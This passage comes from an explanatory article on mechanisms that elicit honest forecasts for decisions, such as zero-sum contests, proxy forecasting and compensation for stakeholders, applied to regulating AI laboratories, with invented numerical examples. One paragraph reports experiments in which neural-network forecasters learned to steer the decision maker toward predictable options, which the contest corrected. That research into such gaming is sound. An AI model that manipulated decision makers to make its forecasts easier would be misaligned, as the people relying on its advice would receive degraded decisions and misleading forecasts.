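| What she reports (invented example) | What the government does | Her average payment |
|---|---|---|
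| The truth | Makes the offer | 0 |
| 10% for the offer | Makes the offer, because it believes the other forecast | −0.16 |
| 60% for the threat | Makes the threat | −0.1225 |

Believing the more favourable forecast prevents a forecaster from vetoing a good option. If the government believed the less favourable one, she could call the option hopeless, and nobody would test her claim. Averaging two forecasters' reports also works if the government maximises expected value, but with three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest.

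The contest gives forecasters no strict incentive to be honest about a rejected option, but it limits how inaccurate their forecasts can be. If one forecaster badly understates such an option, the other can give it a forecast favorable enough that the government chooses it, and then win the contest. Under the quadratic rule, the error in each forecast is therefore no larger than the number of points by which the option trails the leader.

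The paper's published version, from 2025, adds an example of hospital patients whose risk of death is 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. To get the highest score, a lone forecaster would report the 90% risk with ordinary care truthfully but claim that the risk with extra care was even higher. The hospital would then withhold the extra care, and 90% of the patients would die, which is easier to forecast than 20%. The published version also requires that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about whichever option the decision maker takes, even if it takes the wrong one. Hudson proves that, among symmetric payments, only those with this zero-sum form meet this requirement.

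All these proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true chances. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* explains what happens when some don't. Suppose the other forecaster knows nothing about the treaty and gives both options 50%. His score is 0.75 whatever happens, so subtracting it no longer cancels the benefit of an easy forecast. If the government averages the two reports, an informed forecaster who is honest gets a net score of 0. If she instead puts the offer at 10%, the government makes the threat and her expected net score is 0.0625.

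Private information causes another problem, similar to the one with the trick coin. The government's choice of an option reveals something about what the other forecasters reported. Each forecaster therefore does best by reporting the option's chance of success given that the government takes it, instead of its chance if someone imposed it. The post expresses doubt that any version of the contest can get honest reports from forecasters with private information.

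The contest therefore works best when neither forecaster knows more than the other, but then neither earns anything from it, so the government has to pay them a fixed fee. Humans who have done different research are poorly suited to the contest, while two copies of one AI model are better suited, provided each copy assumes it controls only its own forecast.

Hudson tested the contest by training small neural networks to forecast the results of eight options, each with eight possible outcomes. Without the contest, the networks learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable options. Their forecasts for the chosen options kept improving, but their average accuracy across all options fell, and the decision maker's results stopped getting better. With the contest, accuracy and results both kept improving. It also corrected networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker.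 In one version, the competing forecasts came from the same network but differed slightly, so the method can tolerate small disagreements. The experiments didn't test forecasters with substantially different information.

### Forecasting something the regulator will see anyway

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes paying forecasters for predicting a proxy, a piece of evidence about how well an option would work, instead of the result of the policy. The decision maker sees the proxy whatever it decides, so forecasters can't gain by steering the choice.

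In the simplest of their three designs, the decision maker has its own evidence. Suppose a regulator secretly tries the testing rule at one company. If the rule would prevent a disaster, the trial has a two-thirds chance of going well. If it wouldn't, the chance is one-third. (Wang and Pfeiffer use evidence of this strength in their simulations.) Everyone starts by thinking the rule has a 50% chance of working.

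An adviser has separate evidence, equally strong, that the rule would work. She now gives it a two-thirds chance, so she expects the trial to have gone well with probability

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or about 56%

The regulator works backwards from her 56% to her two-thirds, then combines that with the trial result. If the trial went well, the chance that the rule would work is 80%. If the trial went badly, the chance goes back to 50%.

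The regulator pays her using a market scoring rule. At $10,000 per unit of score, moving the forecast from 50% to 56% earns her $31 on average. If the regulator could pay her for forecasting whether the rule would work, the same evidence would earn her $278. The regulator therefore has to pay more per unit of score when the proxy is weak to give her the same incentive.

If the regulator can run a trial of only one rule, it can choose that rule at random and keep the choice secret until the forecasts are in. The regulator then randomizes only the trial, not the decision about which rule becomes law.

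Wang and Pfeiffer's other designs are for decision makers without evidence of their own. In one, the decision maker gives an adviser a share of the benefit from the chosen policy in return for revealing her evidence, and the other participants forecast what she will reveal. The result of the policy must become known, because the adviser's payment depends on it. The adviser also must not take part in the forecasting or collude with the forecasters.

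The remaining design uses two advisers and needs no result. The decision maker asks both about many similar cases and pays them for how often they agree about the same case, minus how often their answers match across different cases. The subtraction removes the reward for always giving the same answer. With the evidence above, two honest advisers agree 56% of the time about the same case and 50% of the time about different ones, so they are paid for the 6-point difference. Advisers who always answered "it works" would agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and earn nothing. The design fails if the two advisers collude, or if either colludes with the forecasters.

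In all three designs, the proxy and the forecasters' evidence have to be independent, except that both depend on whether the policy works. If the regulator's trial and the adviser's research both used the same unusually careful company, the regulator would count the same good news twice. The regulator also has to know how strongly the proxy is related to the outcome.

Wang and Pfeiffer tested the simplest design with programs that learned by trial and error, including one that learned how to turn forecasts into decisions. The decisions became about as good as those of a calculation that used everyone's evidence. But the programs faced the same kind of choice repeatedly and saw the results, whereas there is no record of AI disasters from which to learn how well a trial at one company predicts them.

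### When the adviser has a stake

The analysis so far has assumed that advisers care only about their payments. But the people who know most about an AI laboratory often work for it or own part of it, so a rule that binds the laboratory affects them directly. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) notes that the remedy of choosing at random is unavailable when the stake is the adviser's own.

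Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes to cancel the stake. Under what he calls a compensation rule, the adviser receives

an ordinary proper score − whatever she gains from the decision

If the decision costs her money, her gain is negative, and subtracting it means paying her back. Her total benefit is then just the score, so she has the same reason to be honest as someone with no stake in the decision.

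Boutilier's proof covers only events that the decision can't affect. In his example, a division head forecasts demand for a new product, and that demand doesn't depend on whether the company develops it. The effect of an AI rule does depend on whether the regulator adopts it. The regulator can still use Othman and Sandholm's formula as the score once it has cancelled an adviser's stake, because she is then in the position of an indifferent expert.

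For example, suppose a regulator asks one employee of a laboratory to compare a safety rule with no rule. She knows the laboratory has a 90% chance of avoiding a serious accident with the rule and an 80% chance without it. The rule would reduce the value of her shares by $20,000. If she is honest, the regulator adopts the rule. If she falsely says the chance with the rule is only 70%, the regulator doesn't adopt it. A score of 1 is worth $10,000.

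| Invented example | Honest report, rule adopted | Lie, no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average score payment | $8,100 | $6,400 |
| Effect on her shares | −$20,000 | 0 |
| Total without compensation | −$11,900 | $6,400 |
| Compensation | $20,000 | 0 |
| Total with compensation | $8,100 | $6,400 |

An accident would also lower the share price, but the regulator doesn't need to compensate her for that loss if it would be the same with and without the rule. The risk of that loss gives her another reason to help the regulator avoid accidents.

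The regulator could create the same incentive by charging her $20,000 if there is no rule, but she would then refuse to take part. Boutilier shows that to be sure she takes part, the regulator must leave her at least as well off as if it had made her favourite decision without asking her. An investor who owned $100 million of the laboratory's shares and expected the rule to cut their value by 2% would need $2 million. Boutilier recommends choosing experts whose interests are small or already close to the decision maker's, or who can't refuse to give a forecast.

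The regulator also has to know what each decision is worth to the adviser under each outcome. If it knows each amount only to within a range of width δ, she can gain as much as 2δ by lying. This limit falls to δ if the regulator uses the same point in every range, such as the midpoint. Suppose the regulator knows only that the rule would cost the employee between $15,000 and $25,000, so it pays her $20,000. If her true loss is $25,000, she would still gain $5,000 by preventing the rule, while honesty raises her score payment by only $1,700. If the regulator makes a score of 1 worth $30,000, honesty raises that payment by $5,100, which is more than she would gain by preventing the rule.

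Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, identifies a problem that higher payments can't fix. An adviser's report may influence how someone later judges the result. Della Penna shows that honest advice survives if

γ > D + 2Lε

where γ is what honesty earns her when she can't influence the judgment, D is her interest in the decision, L is how much her payment depends on the judgment, and ε is how much her report can change it. Raising the payment raises both γ and L, so it can overcome D but not ε. If the employee's report argues that certain faults are harmless, and the official who later decides what counts as a serious accident relies on that report, paying her more also makes slanting it more profitable. The regulator should have someone who hasn't read her report judge the result.

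The regulator can easily count an employee's shares, but it is less likely to know how much she values her colleagues' good opinion or whether she expects to lose her job. It still has to check how many shares she owns on the day of the decision. If she has secretly sold them, she has no loss to be compensated for, and the $20,000 becomes a bonus for getting the rule adopted.

Asking more people who have a stake in the decision costs more, since each may need compensation. In a market, an early forecaster also doesn't know whether later forecasts will change the decision, so she may misstate her forecast to increase her compensation. Boutilier leaves this problem largely open.

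### Comparing the methods

The lottery from the earlier sections is included for contrast.

| Method | What advisers have a strict reason to report honestly | Number of advisers | Can the decision maker always take the best-looking option? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with reweighted scores | The result of every option | One or more | No | Every option has some chance, and advisers have no stake |
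| Shares in the result | The best option and its average value | Usually one | Yes | The decision maker can value the outcome, and the adviser has no other stake |
| Zero-sum contest | The result of the option taken | Two or more | Yes | Advisers have the same beliefs and no stake |
| Proxy forecasts | Their evidence about each option that the proxy might test | One or more forecasters, plus one or two advisers if the decision maker has no evidence | Yes | The proxy is independent evidence with a known link to the outcome, and nobody colludes |
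| Compensation | Whatever the score would elicit from someone without a stake | One; more are costly | Yes | The decision maker knows the adviser's stake |

Shares, contests and compensation remove reasons to lie, but they do not correct outside confounding. The traders in the invented pause example were honest, and their prices were still misleading. If the government keeps pausing mostly after incidents and scores forecasts only for the choice it makes, an honest adviser will give the same 16% and 9% under any of these methods.

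The government can keep incidents from affecting the choice by promising to follow the adviser's recommendation whatever else happens, as with a binding market. An adviser with shares would then recommend a pause. Incidents can affect the choice again if officials can overrule her and cancel her shares when something alarms them.

Proxy forecasts avoid selection at one step, because the result of a trial doesn't depend on what the government later decides. But the government still has to estimate the risk of disaster from that result. If it learns how to do this from past policies, and governments adopted those policies mostly in dangerous times, its estimate will still be confounded.

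A government with secret intelligence can also use Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme to ask for a separate recommendation for each thing it might know, such as "if there has been an incident" and "if there has not". It then follows the recommendation that applies, and the adviser's shares pay according to the result in that case. In the pause example, the adviser would recommend a pause either way. As with splitting a market, this works only for confounders the government listed before asking.
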